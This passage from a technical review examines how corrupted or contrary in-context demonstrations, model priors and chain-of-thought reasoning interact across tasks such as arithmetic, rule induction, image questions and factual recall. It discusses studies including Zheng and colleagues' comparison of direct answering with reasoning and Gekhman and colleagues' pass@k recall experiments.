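Corrupted examples reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, put factual mistakes such as "5 + 3 = 7" into the rationales they gave to the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Accuracy fell only slightly on GSM8K (27.4% to 24.4%) and on questions about dates (45.2% to 44.8%), and it rose slightly on sorting numbers. On a sports task it fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, well below the 71.1% the model scored when answering directly.

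The sports task asks whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. A correct rationale names the player's sport, then the action's sport, and the answer is yes if they match. The corrupted rationales gave the wrong sport for the action. The damage was probably so large because the whole answer depends on the comparison that this mistake spoils, whereas a wrong sum in a word problem is one error among several steps. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that a score just below 50% may mean the model was actively producing wrong answers. But if it had learned to reverse its answers, it would have scored about 6%, so the corrupted demonstrations neutralised what the model knew without overriding it.

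Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, found large drops in accuracy with only three demonstrations in the prompt. They kept every question, answer and correct step, but inserted steps that were either irrelevant (such as a remark that Earth has five oceans) or wrong. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy, averaged over three noise levels.

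| Task | Clean | Irrelevant steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in base 9 | 46.4% | 32.1% | 13.1% |
| Addition in base 11 | 23.9% | 14.5% | 8.1% |
| Turning commands into symbols | 32.7% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| Family relationships | 45.7% | 42.7% | 32.8% |

With the most noise, base-9 accuracy fell to 6.0%. The wrong steps were sums like 5 + 9 = 14, which are correct in base 10, so the corruption favoured the model's usual arithmetic over the base-9 rules in the clean demonstrations. Part of the loss may therefore come from the model returning to its prior when the evidence against it became less clear, which makes the drop weaker evidence that a model follows bad rationales. That can't explain the loss on family relationships, where the wrong steps were simply wrong.

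These results fit the trend that Wang, Min and colleagues described. GSM8K needs ordinary arithmetic, which a model can do without demonstrations. A model adding in base 9 relies on the demonstrations much more, so bad ones can reduce its accuracy more. The studies also used different models and kinds of corruption, so prior knowledge may not be the only reason their results differ.

### Forty corrupted demonstrations

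All of these prompts were short. Yang and colleagues extended the test to 40 demonstrations, using Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and Qwen2.5 (32 billion), though they report only some of the results.

Before corrupting any examples, the researchers gave models worked examples from the wrong task, such as sports questions or coin flips before a GSM8K problem, and counted the kinds of words in the models' rationales. The models picked up connecting words such as "so" and "therefore" from the examples, but still wrote numbers and operators and did the arithmetic. Some of these mismatched prompts worked nearly as well as GSM8K examples, and much better than "Let's think step by step".

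A difference between the demonstrations may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that irrelevant rationales ruin performance. Each of Yang and colleagues' rationales fitted its own question, even if the question came from another task. In the prompts that ruined performance, the rationale didn't fit the question above it. Yang and colleagues' prompts could therefore teach a model to reason about whatever question it is given, while the others could teach it that its reasoning needn't address the question.

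For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues started with the few demonstrations that Wei, Wang and colleagues had published for each task, and had GPT-4 produce another 40. They corrupted either the answer or the rationale:

| Task | False answer, sound rationale | False rationale, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip | "yes" and "no" exchanged | "flipped" becomes "not flipped", "is" becomes "not is" |
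| Date Understanding | a random date | dates moved 30 days later |
| GSM8K | a random number | plus exchanged with minus, times with divide |

With four or five demonstrations, models scored about the same on corrupted prompts as on clean ones, in line with the earlier work. The gap widened as demonstrations were added. At 40 demonstrations, both kinds of corruption cut accuracy on Date Understanding and GSM8K roughly in half. False answers caused the largest drop in accuracy on Coin Flip, where the 8-billion-parameter model systematically gave the opposite label. False rationales made little difference on that task.

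Yang and colleagues conclude that the prior dominates when there are few demonstrations, but that the prompt comes to dominate as more are added. They present the Coin Flip result as a challenge to Jerry Wei and colleagues, who had found that small models don't flip their predictions.

They also recorded the probability of each token the models generated. These probabilities stayed steady after clean demonstrations and fluctuated more after corrupted ones, which they interpret as a sign that the models had detected the errors. A simpler explanation is that a corrupted prompt leaves two plausible continuations, the true one and the one that matches the examples, and the model splits its probability between them. It could do this without detecting that the examples were wrong.

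### Was it the reasoning or the number of examples?

The false-answer experiment has no direct-answering arm. Every corrupted prompt contained rationales, so the results don't show how far the models would have moved if they had seen the same 40 wrong answers without reasoning. The experiment measures only the effect of changing the number of demonstrations.

Results from direct answering suggest that the number of demonstrations may be enough. The 8-billion-parameter model in this study is Llama 3.1, whose base version fell clearly below chance on film reviews when Krishna Kumar gave it eight flipped demonstrations without reasoning. In Halawi and colleagues' experiments, also without rationales, GPT-J increasingly chose the labels implied by the wrong demonstrations. On tasks with more than two labels, its rate of doing so relative to chance had doubled by 40 demonstrations. Small models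 can flip their labels, as Yang and colleagues say, but they can also do so without reasoning.

Coin Flip is also an odd choice for testing a prior. It involves no probability, although Yang and colleagues describe it as a test of reasoning about probability. A typical puzzle says that a coin starts heads up, Ana flips it and Ben doesn't, and asks whether it is still heads up. The answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. The model computes it from the question, so there is no stored fact about Ana's coin to conflict with a different answer.

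A false-answer demonstration reasons correctly that one flip leaves the coin tails up, then answers "yes". A model can follow this pattern by reasoning correctly and changing only the final answer. It has to give up the ordinary meaning of "yes", which is part of the semantic prior, but nothing it knows about coins. The rationale may make this change easier because it states the true result just before the answer, so the model only has to write "yes" after "tails". A rationale might have helped Gemma-2 27B with the inverted version of Navigate in the same way. If rationales do help this way, reasoning makes a model better at following flipped labels by making the new rule easier to apply, without weakening the prior.

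A direct-answering condition on Coin Flip would also need runs with true labels, because reasoning makes a model better at the puzzle itself. Suppose a model solves it 95% of the time with reasoning and 60% without, and flipped demonstrations make it reverse 80% of its answers in both conditions. It would score 23% with reasoning, which looks like a clear override of the prior, and 44% without, which looks like guessing.

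The results on Date Understanding and GSM8K are even harder to interpret. The false answers there were random, so the model had no new rule to learn, except perhaps that the answer is unrelated to the reasoning. A model that learns this will score badly even if its arithmetic is unaffected. Yang and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they could not distinguish this from worse arithmetic. Scoring the intermediate steps would do so, as Wang, Min and colleagues did with the numbers in each rationale.

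The false rationales have a different problem. Exchanging the operators turns 5 + 4 = 9 into 5 − 4 = 9. A model that ignores this change will get its sums right, and so will one that imitates it perfectly, because it will write a minus sign but still add. Accuracy falls only if the model copies the minus sign and then subtracts as usual. The halved scores on GSM8K may therefore come from the model applying its prior for arithmetic to rationales that the demonstrations have distorted. The stable score on Coin Flip is consistent with a model that either ignores the corruption or has learned it completely.

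### Emotions, morals and the opposite effect of size

Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, did compare rationales with direct answers, and they reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their main prompts used genuine demonstrations, but they chose tasks on which reasonable people disagree, so a dataset's labels can still conflict with the model's own judgement. One dataset labels texts with any of six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and authority. The other labels emotions, which the researchers grouped into seven clusters. A text can have several labels.

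An expert wrote the rationales for the demonstrations. The six models were chat or instruction-tuned versions from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini). Each received 5 or 15 demonstrations with rationales, or 5, 25 or 45 without, and labeled 100 test texts per dataset.

Rationales did not improve on direct answers for moral concerns. For emotions, they helped the smallest model a great deal and the best models very little. If reasoning weakened the prior, the models should have moved towards the dataset's labels, but the larger ones mostly didn't.

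To measure the priors, Chochlakis and colleagues built prompts in which the text, the labels and the rationale of each demonstration came from three different examples, drawn independently. In symbols,

p(x, y, r) = p(x) · p(y) · p(r)

where x is the text, y its set of labels and r the rationale. This extends Pan and colleagues' random-label test of task recognition to rationales. Nothing in the prompt connects a text to its labels, so any sensible answers must come from the prior.

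They then compared the model's answers after a genuine prompt with its answers after a scrambled one, and separately with the dataset's labels. One similarity measure is the number of labels that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a model answers "anger, sadness" after both prompts and the dataset has "anger, fear", the similarity to the prior is 1 and the similarity to the dataset is 1/3.

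The larger and more capable models gave answers closer to the prior than to the dataset's labels. When the researchers scrambled the rationales, the smaller models' answers were usually closer to the dataset's labels than to the prior. Scrambling only the labels made little difference, which suggests that these models relied more on the rationales than on the labels.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the dataset, because two runs of one model share all of that model's quirks, while people's labels contain disagreements that no model could predict. Even if a model learned everything it could from the demonstrations, its outputs could still agree more with each other than with the annotators' labels. The finding that rationales didn't raise larger models' scores is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this comparison, although 100 texts per dataset is a small sample.

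One result also fits poorly with the claim that larger models virtually disregard the prompt. The researchers read GPT-4o mini's outputs and judged whether its labels followed from its rationales. On moral concerns, 87% of labels did after genuine demonstrations but only 48% after scrambled ones, although 81% of the rationales were still reasonable. The model kept reasoning from its prior, but the scrambled examples seem to have made its answers follow from that reasoning less often. There was no such effect on emotions. Random false answers could have had much the same effect on Yang and colleagues' models on GSM8K.

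Larger models follow the prompt more when labels are flipped but less here, probably mainly because the prompts contain different kinds of evidence. Flipped demonstrations all fit one simple rule, which a model can apply everywhere once it finds it. The annotators' departures from a model's judgement follow no simple rule, and seven emotion clusters allow 128 combinations of labels. Fifteen demonstrations give little information about those departures, so a model with good judgement may do best to keep relying on that judgement.

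The measurements inside the Qwen3 models fit this explanation. The prior also grew with model size there, but twelve demonstrations of the same swap outweighed it. When demonstrations give weak or inconsistent evidence, most of the visible effect of size is the stronger prior.

Training may add to the effect, since instruction tuning can strengthen a prior, as it did in PaLM. The "larger" models in this study were often also newer and trained on different data, so the trend doesn't reflect size alone. If scrambled rationales confuse a small model, its answers will also change, and the method will register a weak prior even though the cause is the model's limited ability.

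### Strong models and a bare instruction to reason

If a model already reasons well, worked examples may add nothing. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts containing worked examples with a plain instruction to reason step by step. It tested instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems.

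Once the researchers corrected a scoring error, the bare instruction did as well as eight worked examples or better in most comparisons. Examples had seemed to help because the standard scoring software took the last number in an output as the answer, while models without examples put their answer in a box, as instructed. Better examples, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 or the stronger Qwen2.5-Max, improved on ordinary ones but rarely beat the bare instruction by much. Only weak or old models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, gained clearly from examples.

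Yang and colleagues also tried long rationales from reasoning models and reported large gains. With two of the three sets, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 26.8% to about 46% on GSM8K. Their baseline was a prompt with short worked examples, though, so this doesn't conflict with the finding that strong models do just as well with no examples.

Cheng and colleagues then replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffled the words, or blanked out the examples entirely. Most of the Qwen2.5 models' scores barely changed, and Cheng and colleagues concluded that strong models largely ignore worked examples. If so, in the earlier notation, P(r | X, q) is close to P(r | q), the model's prior over reasoning when it sees no examples.

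To say that the model ignores the examples is too strong for one of their own results. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong with the bare instruction and 182 with eight examples, but only 91 questions were wrong in both cases. Adding the examples therefore changed many answers but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Any small edit to the prompt may have this effect, and a control with trivially different prompts would show how much of it is due to the examples.

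Like random labels, blanked-out examples are a weak test of whether a model can override its prior, because they contain no rule that conflicts with it. Forty examples that all make the same mistake are a stronger test because the repeated mistake is such a rule. The results do show that a strong model's reasoning on familiar mathematics comes mostly from its training, so asking it to reason step by step draws on the prior at least as much as on the prompt.

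### Thinking switched on while examples oppose a prior

The missing comparison would give the same model demonstrations that oppose its prior, once with reasoning and once without. An experiment with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, comes close. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to contradict what a model would expect. One shows a peacock with three legs, and a model asked to count the legs often answers "2". The demonstrations are other pictures, such as one of a five-legged dog, paired with truthful answers to show that the model should answer from what is in the image.

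In the main tests, with thinking turned off, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 27.2 points for Qwen3-VL 235B and 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 3 points in either model. Smaller versions gained less on the altered pictures. Experiments with flipped labels show a similar effect of model size, as does a control that used shuffled labels on simple shapes. In that control, 32 demonstrations lowered the largest model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5% but left the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy unchanged.

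The demonstrations also improved accuracy when the prompt stated the prior explicitly. When the researchers put a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before each counting question, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy without demonstrations fell from 33.0% to 28.9%, but 16 demonstrations still added 22.1 points, about as much as they did without the sentence.

Wang, Wu and colleagues then repeated the test with the models reasoning before they answered. If reasoning weakened the prior, the demonstrations should have had more effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3-VL scored about the same as the ordinary ones at 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Thinking improved the scores of the small Gemma 4 model, E4B, but gave no consistent gain at 31 billion parameters.

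This is mild evidence against the idea that reasoning helps examples overcome a prior, and it may not apply to text. The answer is visible in the picture, whereas following a flipped label means adopting a rule that contradicts the model's prior. The two Qwen3-VL versions also have different weights, so only Gemma 4 allows a comparison of the same model with thinking on and off. The thinking runs stopped at 1,024 tokens, and those without an answer by then got no credit. The reported scores combine ordinary and altered pictures, so thinking could have helped on the altered ones and hurt on the rest without changing the total much.

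## Reasoning on and off when the answer must come from the examples

Yang and colleagues gave models 40 corrupted worked examples but didn't run the same test without reasoning. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with direct answering on tasks where a model must work out a hidden rule from correct demonstrations. Models did better when they answered directly. On these tasks, written reasoning seems to weaken the influence of the demonstrations, which is the opposite of weakening the prior.

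### The same demonstrations in both conditions

In one task, the demonstrations turn [81, 18, 0, 41, 0, 89] into [41, 0, 89] and [43, 47, 41, 83, 0, 22] into [22], and the model has to do the same to a new list. The rule is to keep everything after the first zero.

Both versions of a prompt contain the same demonstrations, none of which includes a rationale. One version asks for the answer "without any explanation", and the other asks the model to reason first. In the earlier notation, X and q stay the same, and the only difference is whether the model writes r.

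Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models on 8,594 items from nine datasets. The models ranged from open ones with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The table shows average accuracy:

| Dataset | Task | Demonstrations | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Transform a grid | 2–10 | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| MiniARC | Transform a small grid | 2–8 | 17.1% | 10.4% |
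| 1D-ARC | Transform a single row | 3 | 41.3% | 34.9% |
| RAVEN | Complete a row of symbols | 2 | 17.3% | 7.4% |
| List Function | Transform a list of numbers | 3 | 44.6% | 38.8% |
| SCAN | Turn commands into actions | 5–8 | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| MiniSCAN | Translate invented words | 14 | 20.9% | 17.2% |
| COGS | Translate sentences into an artificial language | 10 | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| SALT | Translate English by invented rules | 4 | 37.7% | 34.2% |

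Direct answering scored 5.1 points higher than reasoning on average, a relative advantage of 20%. The result was consistent across models, and reasoning raised the score in only 16 of the 142 pairings of a model with a dataset. More elaborate reasoning prompts did even worse. One that alternates thoughts, actions and observations scored 8.0 points below direct answering, and one that has the model imagine a discussion among three experts scored 9.6 points below.

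On COGS and List Function, the gap widened as the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 3 to 15. We would expect this if models make less use of each demonstration when they reason.

The number of points lost to reasoning hardly depends on model size. The Llama 3.1 models lost an average of 4.9 points at 8 billion parameters, 5.6 at 70 billion and 4.7 at 405 billion. Because the larger models score much higher when they answer directly, they lose a smaller share of their score, falling from 31% at 8 billion parameters to 16% at 70 billion and 11% at 405 billion.

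The models had to write all their reasoning inside a single field of a structured data format, which may have made the reasoning worse than it would have been in ordinary prose. Repeating the test with free-text reasoning would show how much of the loss comes from the format.

### Filler text and moved rationales

A rationale puts text between the demonstrations and the answer, and the distance alone could do harm. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models write meaningless filler before they answered. The models either recited one to eight Shakespeare sonnets or counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. The filler was 150 to 1,200 tokens long, while a typical rationale had 150 to 500. (Other researchers have tried filler with factual questions, which the next section covers.)

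Scores generally fell as the filler got longer, except for counting down on COGS, where models often refused to start from 200 or 400. So text before the answer can lower accuracy even if it contains no reasoning. But on MiniARC and COGS, models did better after filler than after their own reasoning, even when the filler was longer. The distance between the examples and the answer therefore can't fully explain the drop, and the content of the reasoning probably lowers accuracy too.

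In a second test, the researchers placed rationales the models had already written before the demonstrations and asked for a direct answer. The models could still read the reasoning, but it no longer separated the demonstrations from the answer. Scores rose substantially, though not to the level of direct answering without rationales. This again suggests that both the content of the reasoning and the distance it puts between the demonstrations and the answer matter.

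However, the second test changed more than the position of the rationale. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove any final answer from it, so the tested model could no longer copy a wrong conclusion it had just written. Some of the improvement may come from this edit. Testing the edited rationale in its usual place would show how much.

Distance could matter through the lookup heads that Gao and Gao found. If each head has a roughly fixed amount of attention, a long rationale may leave less of it for the demonstrations. This is a guess, because Zheng and colleagues measured only answers.

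### Right answers after wrong rules

To answer by reasoning, a model has to infer the rule and then apply it. Zheng and colleagues tested the two steps separately on List Function and MiniSCAN. In one prompt, the model had to state the rule behind the demonstrations, and in another, it received the true rule and had to apply it to a new input. All six models were better at applying rules than at inferring them.

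On MiniSCAN, the models got both steps right for 5.3% of items but answered 16.7% correctly with ordinary reasoning. Many correct answers therefore seem to come without a correct rule. However, the 5.3% combines two separate runs, so a model may have failed to state a rule in one run but found it in the run that produced its answer.

An example from List Function avoids this problem because the rule and the answer appear in the same output. Llama 3.1 405B had to transform [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93]. It wrote a complicated function that compares neighbouring numbers and would have returned [89, 21, 53, 40], but it then gave the correct answer, [53, 40, 93]. The model must have relied on the demonstrations in a way that its rationale didn't describe.

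Zheng and colleagues argue that an unwritten process, similar to direct answering, often produces the correct answer despite flawed reasoning. Among questions that models answered correctly after reasoning, cases where the model could answer directly but couldn't state the rule outnumbered cases where it could state the rule but couldn't answer directly, by 7.5 to 1 on List Function and 3.6 to 1 on MiniSCAN. These ratios probably exaggerate the role of the unwritten process, because stating a complete rule is usually harder than giving one answer that fits it.

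### Models trained to reason at length

The main experiment left out reasoning models because the ones the researchers considered couldn't answer directly. The researchers separately compared three reasoning models with four ordinary models that answered directly, on MiniARC, COGS and RAVEN. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens, but two of them scored lower than all four ordinary models. QwQ-32B averaged 13.5% and o1-mini 18.7%, while the ordinary models averaged between 22.5% and 28.4%.

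The third, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 26.8% on these three datasets. DeepSeek-V3, which also has 671 billion parameters, averaged 26.5% when it answered directly but only 12.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning thus avoided the loss that ordinary chain-of-thought prompting caused in DeepSeek-V3, but brought almost no gain over direct answers.

The average also hides differences between tasks. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3's direct answers by 6.5 points on RAVEN but trailed them by 6.8 on COGS. Of the seven models, o1-mini scored highest on MiniARC, at 30.2%, and lowest on COGS, at 10.6%.

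In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) found a clearer advantage for reasoning models. They gave 15 models between 4 and 2,048 examples of what a hidden function does, using 693 functions from introductory programming exercises. Two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, clearly beat the other 13. The best model, o1-mini, scored below 70%, and most models, including GPT-4o, scored below 40%.

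All the models in that study could reason before answering, so it doesn't compare reasoning with direct answering, but it does show that a model trained to reason can be good at inferring rules. The type of rule may explain why o1-mini did so well here and so badly on COGS. A model can write down a short program and check it against the examples, but COGS involves many small correspondences between words and symbols, which are harder to state. The programming functions may also be familiar from training, in which case a model's prior would help it guess the rule.

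### Hidden rules in familiar games

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, agree with Zheng and colleagues. They asked models to infer the rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games from records of play. The games mixed ordinary rules with invented ones. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while reasoning models scored below 25%.

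The researchers' analysis of the errors suggests that the models were mostly reasoning badly about the record of play, rather than falling back on the usual rules. In every game, the most common error was doing arithmetic on things that aren't numbers, such as card suits, which accounted for 40% to 61% of failures, depending on the game and model. On its own, the result could also mean that reasoning strengthened the prior, because the ordinary rules agree with what models already know about these games and the invented ones don't.

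The comparison is weaker evidence than Zheng and colleagues' because it uses different models instead of switching reasoning on and off in one model. The study's version of DeepSeek-R1 had 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3, and two of the other three reasoning models were also small versions. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each stated rule was right.

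Jin and colleagues also propose a formula for how errors build up over a rationale:

eₖ = (1 − γα) · eₖ₋₁ − γ · εₖ

Here eₖ is the error after k steps, γ is how much the model updates at each step, α is how relevant the step is (negative if it is misleading), and ε is random noise. They conclude that error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length.

The formula doesn't imply this if γ, α and the amount of noise stay constant. Suppose γ is 0.5, α is 1, the noise has a variance of 1 and the expected squared error starts at 10. The error falls to 2.75 after one step, 0.94 after two and 0.48 after three, then levels off at 0.33. It would rise again only if later steps were worse in some way than earlier ones. That may well happen in long rationales, but it is a separate assumption.

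They also gave reasoning models a template for breaking down the problem, worked examples that avoid arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens, which together raised accuracy on the invented rules. In most games, the guided models did better than the non-reasoning ones. So reasoning doesn't always make a model worse at learning from examples, and much depends on what the model writes.

### A weaker pull from examples is not a stronger prior

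Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where a model has little prior knowledge to fall back on. In MiniSCAN, for example, a model has to learn from the prompt that "throds" becomes "gloiark", and its training contains no competing translation, so a wrong answer can be almost anything. The lower scores show that models made poorer use of the demonstrations, but not that they relied more on what they already knew.

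The same loss could matter more when a prior opposes the demonstrations. With flipped labels, Gao and Gao measured a contribution of 2.87 nats from the demonstrations and 2.52 from word meaning in Qwen3-4B, a margin of 0.35 in favour of the flipped label. If a rationale reduced the demonstrations' contribution by 15%, the margin would be −0.08, and the model would go back to the ordinary label even though its prior was no stronger. But a rationale that correctly states the flip could increase the demonstrations' contribution. We can't tell from tasks without a prior which effect is larger.

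### Altered arithmetic

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, tested models on arithmetic, where their prior is strong. They took simple calculations from GSM8K and changed the rules in nine ways, such as adding a constant to every result, reversing the digits or making "+" mean multiplication. A model saw up to 512 examples and had to apply the same change to a new calculation. The standard prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the study shows how much of the prior remains when models reason, but not how they would have done if they had answered directly.

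The most useful comparison is between two ways of changing the operators. In one, the familiar symbols swap meanings. In the other, arbitrary letters replace them, so that 5 + 4 becomes 5 A 4. These correspond to flipped and unrelated labels. The table shows the accuracy of four Qwen2.5 models:

| Parameters | Letters, 8 examples | Swapped, 8 examples | Letters, 512 examples | Swapped, 512 examples |
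|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 57.8% | 16.5% | 77.3% | 19.5% |
| 14 billion | 88.4% | 20.8% | 98.7% | 44.9% |
| 32 billion | 87.1% | 29.3% | 99.6% | 52.5% |
| 72 billion | 96.4% | 28.8% | 99.6% | 44.5% |

With 512 examples, the 72-billion-parameter model was almost perfect when the operators were letters, but got fewer than half the calculations right when the operators were familiar symbols. The ordinary meaning of "+" still had a large effect even after hundreds of contrary examples and a written rationale. Larger models did better up to a point, but the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the largest one.

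Across all nine changes, the largest Qwen2.5 model reached 51.3% with 512 examples. GPT-5, in its thinking mode, reached 73.7% with eight examples and 87.7% with 512. About 20% of the questions have the same answer under ordinary arithmetic, so a model can get those right without learning anything. GPT-5 can evidently override much of its prior for arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that its thinking tokens help, but GPT-5 differs from Qwen2.5 in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this.

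With more examples, the 72-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer less often on most of the changes. It also gave more answers that were wrong under both the ordinary and altered rules. Direct answering had produced a similar result on rotated news topics, where examples weakened the prior without teaching the new rule.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the 14-billion-parameter model relied more on its prior when the examples disagreed with one another. When each of the 64 examples followed a different altered rule, the model used ordinary arithmetic 44.5% of the time on questions where doing so gives the wrong answer, compared with 14.5% when the examples shared one rule. A model that reasons can therefore still respond to how consistent the examples are.

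Most models did better with a written rule than with examples. The 72-billion-parameter model scored 81.7% with the rule and no examples, 30 points more than with 512 examples and no rule. This supports Zheng and colleagues' finding that inferring a rule is harder than applying it. By contrast, Kossen and colleagues found that telling direct-answering models that the labels were flipped did not help them in long prompts. Reasoning may make a stated rule easier to apply, but the tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

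### When the examples point to the picture

Demonstrations also compete with a prior in the experiment with edited pictures, such as the three-legged peacock. They improved the largest Qwen3-VL models' answers almost entirely on the altered pictures. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the gains were small and much less concentrated on those pictures. For example, 16 demonstrations raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on colour questions by 0.3 points for altered pictures and 6.2 points for ordinary ones. The demonstrations may have taught the larger models to rely on the picture, and the small ones mainly how to answer the question.

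Wang, Wu and colleagues also have direct evidence that the prior causes errors. They identified the parts of the model's representation of a picture that correspond to words such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered. Without demonstrations, this raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on counting legs from 32.1% to 46.3%, while blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2%. With 16 demonstrations and nothing blocked, accuracy was 54.4%. The model could evidently count many of the legs but answered from its knowledge of the animal instead.

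The demonstrations that helped the models override the prior also made them less accurate on ordinary pictures. On colour, the same 16 demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B from 70.0% to 96.7% on altered pictures but lowered it from 91.7% to 87.9% on ordinary ones. On counting, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 7.0 points in this model and 6.3 in the largest. The demonstrations sometimes made these models drop a correct default without any written reasoning.

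Demonstrations also didn't reliably help when the difficulty was visual. When the model had to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes in a picture, with no animal to suggest an answer, demonstrations helped with some numbers and made it worse at others.

Only the small Gemma 4 model improved with thinking turned on, but this comparison pools altered and ordinary pictures, so it could hide a large effect. The main test has 510 altered pictures and 650 ordinary ones, so an 8-point loss on the ordinary pictures would cancel out a 10-point gain on the altered ones. The Qwen3-VL thinking runs also had a 1,024-token limit and used a higher sampling temperature (more randomness in the choice of tokens) than the runs without thinking.

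Even the gain in the small Gemma 4 model may have little to do with its prior. With thinking off, 16 demonstrations changed its accuracy on counting, colour and shape by no more than 0.3 points. Thinking may have helped the model learn from the demonstrations, or may just have made it better at reading pictures.

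## Reasoning on and off when the answer must come from memory

In most experiments, a model gets more closed-book questions right when it reasons first, although it also gets some wrong that it would have got right by answering directly. If reasoning suppressed stored knowledge, the model should get fewer right overall.

### The view in 2024

In 2024 the common view was that chain-of-thought prompting helps with mathematics and logic but does little on questions that test knowledge. The best evidence came from *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which gathered 1,218 published comparisons of reasoning with direct answering from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

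They also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. On the four datasets they classed as tests of knowledge, average accuracy was 73.3% with direct answers and 77.5% with reasoning. Much of this gain probably had little to do with recall. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from cases where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign, which usually means the model was calculating something.

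All 14 models averaged higher on the knowledge datasets when they reasoned, so these results don't show that reasoning suppresses knowledge. They also show little about recall, because all four datasets are multiple choice and the model only has to recognise the right answer among the options. Reasoning clearly helps in more recent experiments, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

### A hundred tries at each question

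In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, three models whose reasoning users can switch on and off. They asked the models the 1,000 short factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which is built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" From EntityQuestions they took only four kinds of question, all with many possible answers, to make lucky guesses rare. They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, for k up to 100.

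All three models did better with reasoning on both sets of questions. The gap often widened as k increased, and in some cases reasoning nearly doubled pass@k, as with Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Direct answering still hadn't caught up after 100 tries. With enough tries, it would catch up if reasoning only made a model settle more reliably on answers it already gives fairly often. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets a model produce facts it would otherwise almost never produce.

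The Qwen3-32B result may partly reflect different sampling settings. Following the developer's advice, the researchers sampled from the most likely tokens making up 95% of the probability when reasoning was on, but only 80% when it was off. The lower cutoff excludes more unusual answers, which can lower pass@100 regardless of what the model knows. Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical settings in both conditions and still did better with reasoning.

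To summarise each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues take the relative improvement in pass@k at every k and average these improvements, giving more weight to larger values of k:

Ω = Σ k · (onₖ − offₖ) / offₖ ÷ Σ k

Here onₖ and offₖ are pass@k with reasoning on and off. If we used only pass@1 and pass@2, and reasoning improved them by 20% and 50%, Ω would be (1 × 20% + 2 × 50%) / 3 = 40%.

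Ω was highest in the weakest of the three models and fell as the models got better. Gekhman and colleagues think weaker models hold more knowledge they can't recall directly. Part of the trend comes from measuring relative improvement, though, because a 5-point gain is a 50% improvement on a score of 10% but only 10% on a score of 50%.

Reasoning could also help by splitting a complicated question into parts. That seems unlikely to be the main reason here, since 903 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions ask for a single fact. The more complex questions gained no more from reasoning than the simple ones, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

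### Filler text and related facts

Why should reasoning help when there is nothing to work out? Gekhman and colleagues tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One possible explanation is that extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. The researchers replaced each rationale with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

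A model might work better in its reasoning mode only because it had more training in that mode. As a control, the researchers kept the mode on but wrote "Let me think." only once. The model did better when they repeated the sentence, so the length of the filler matters.

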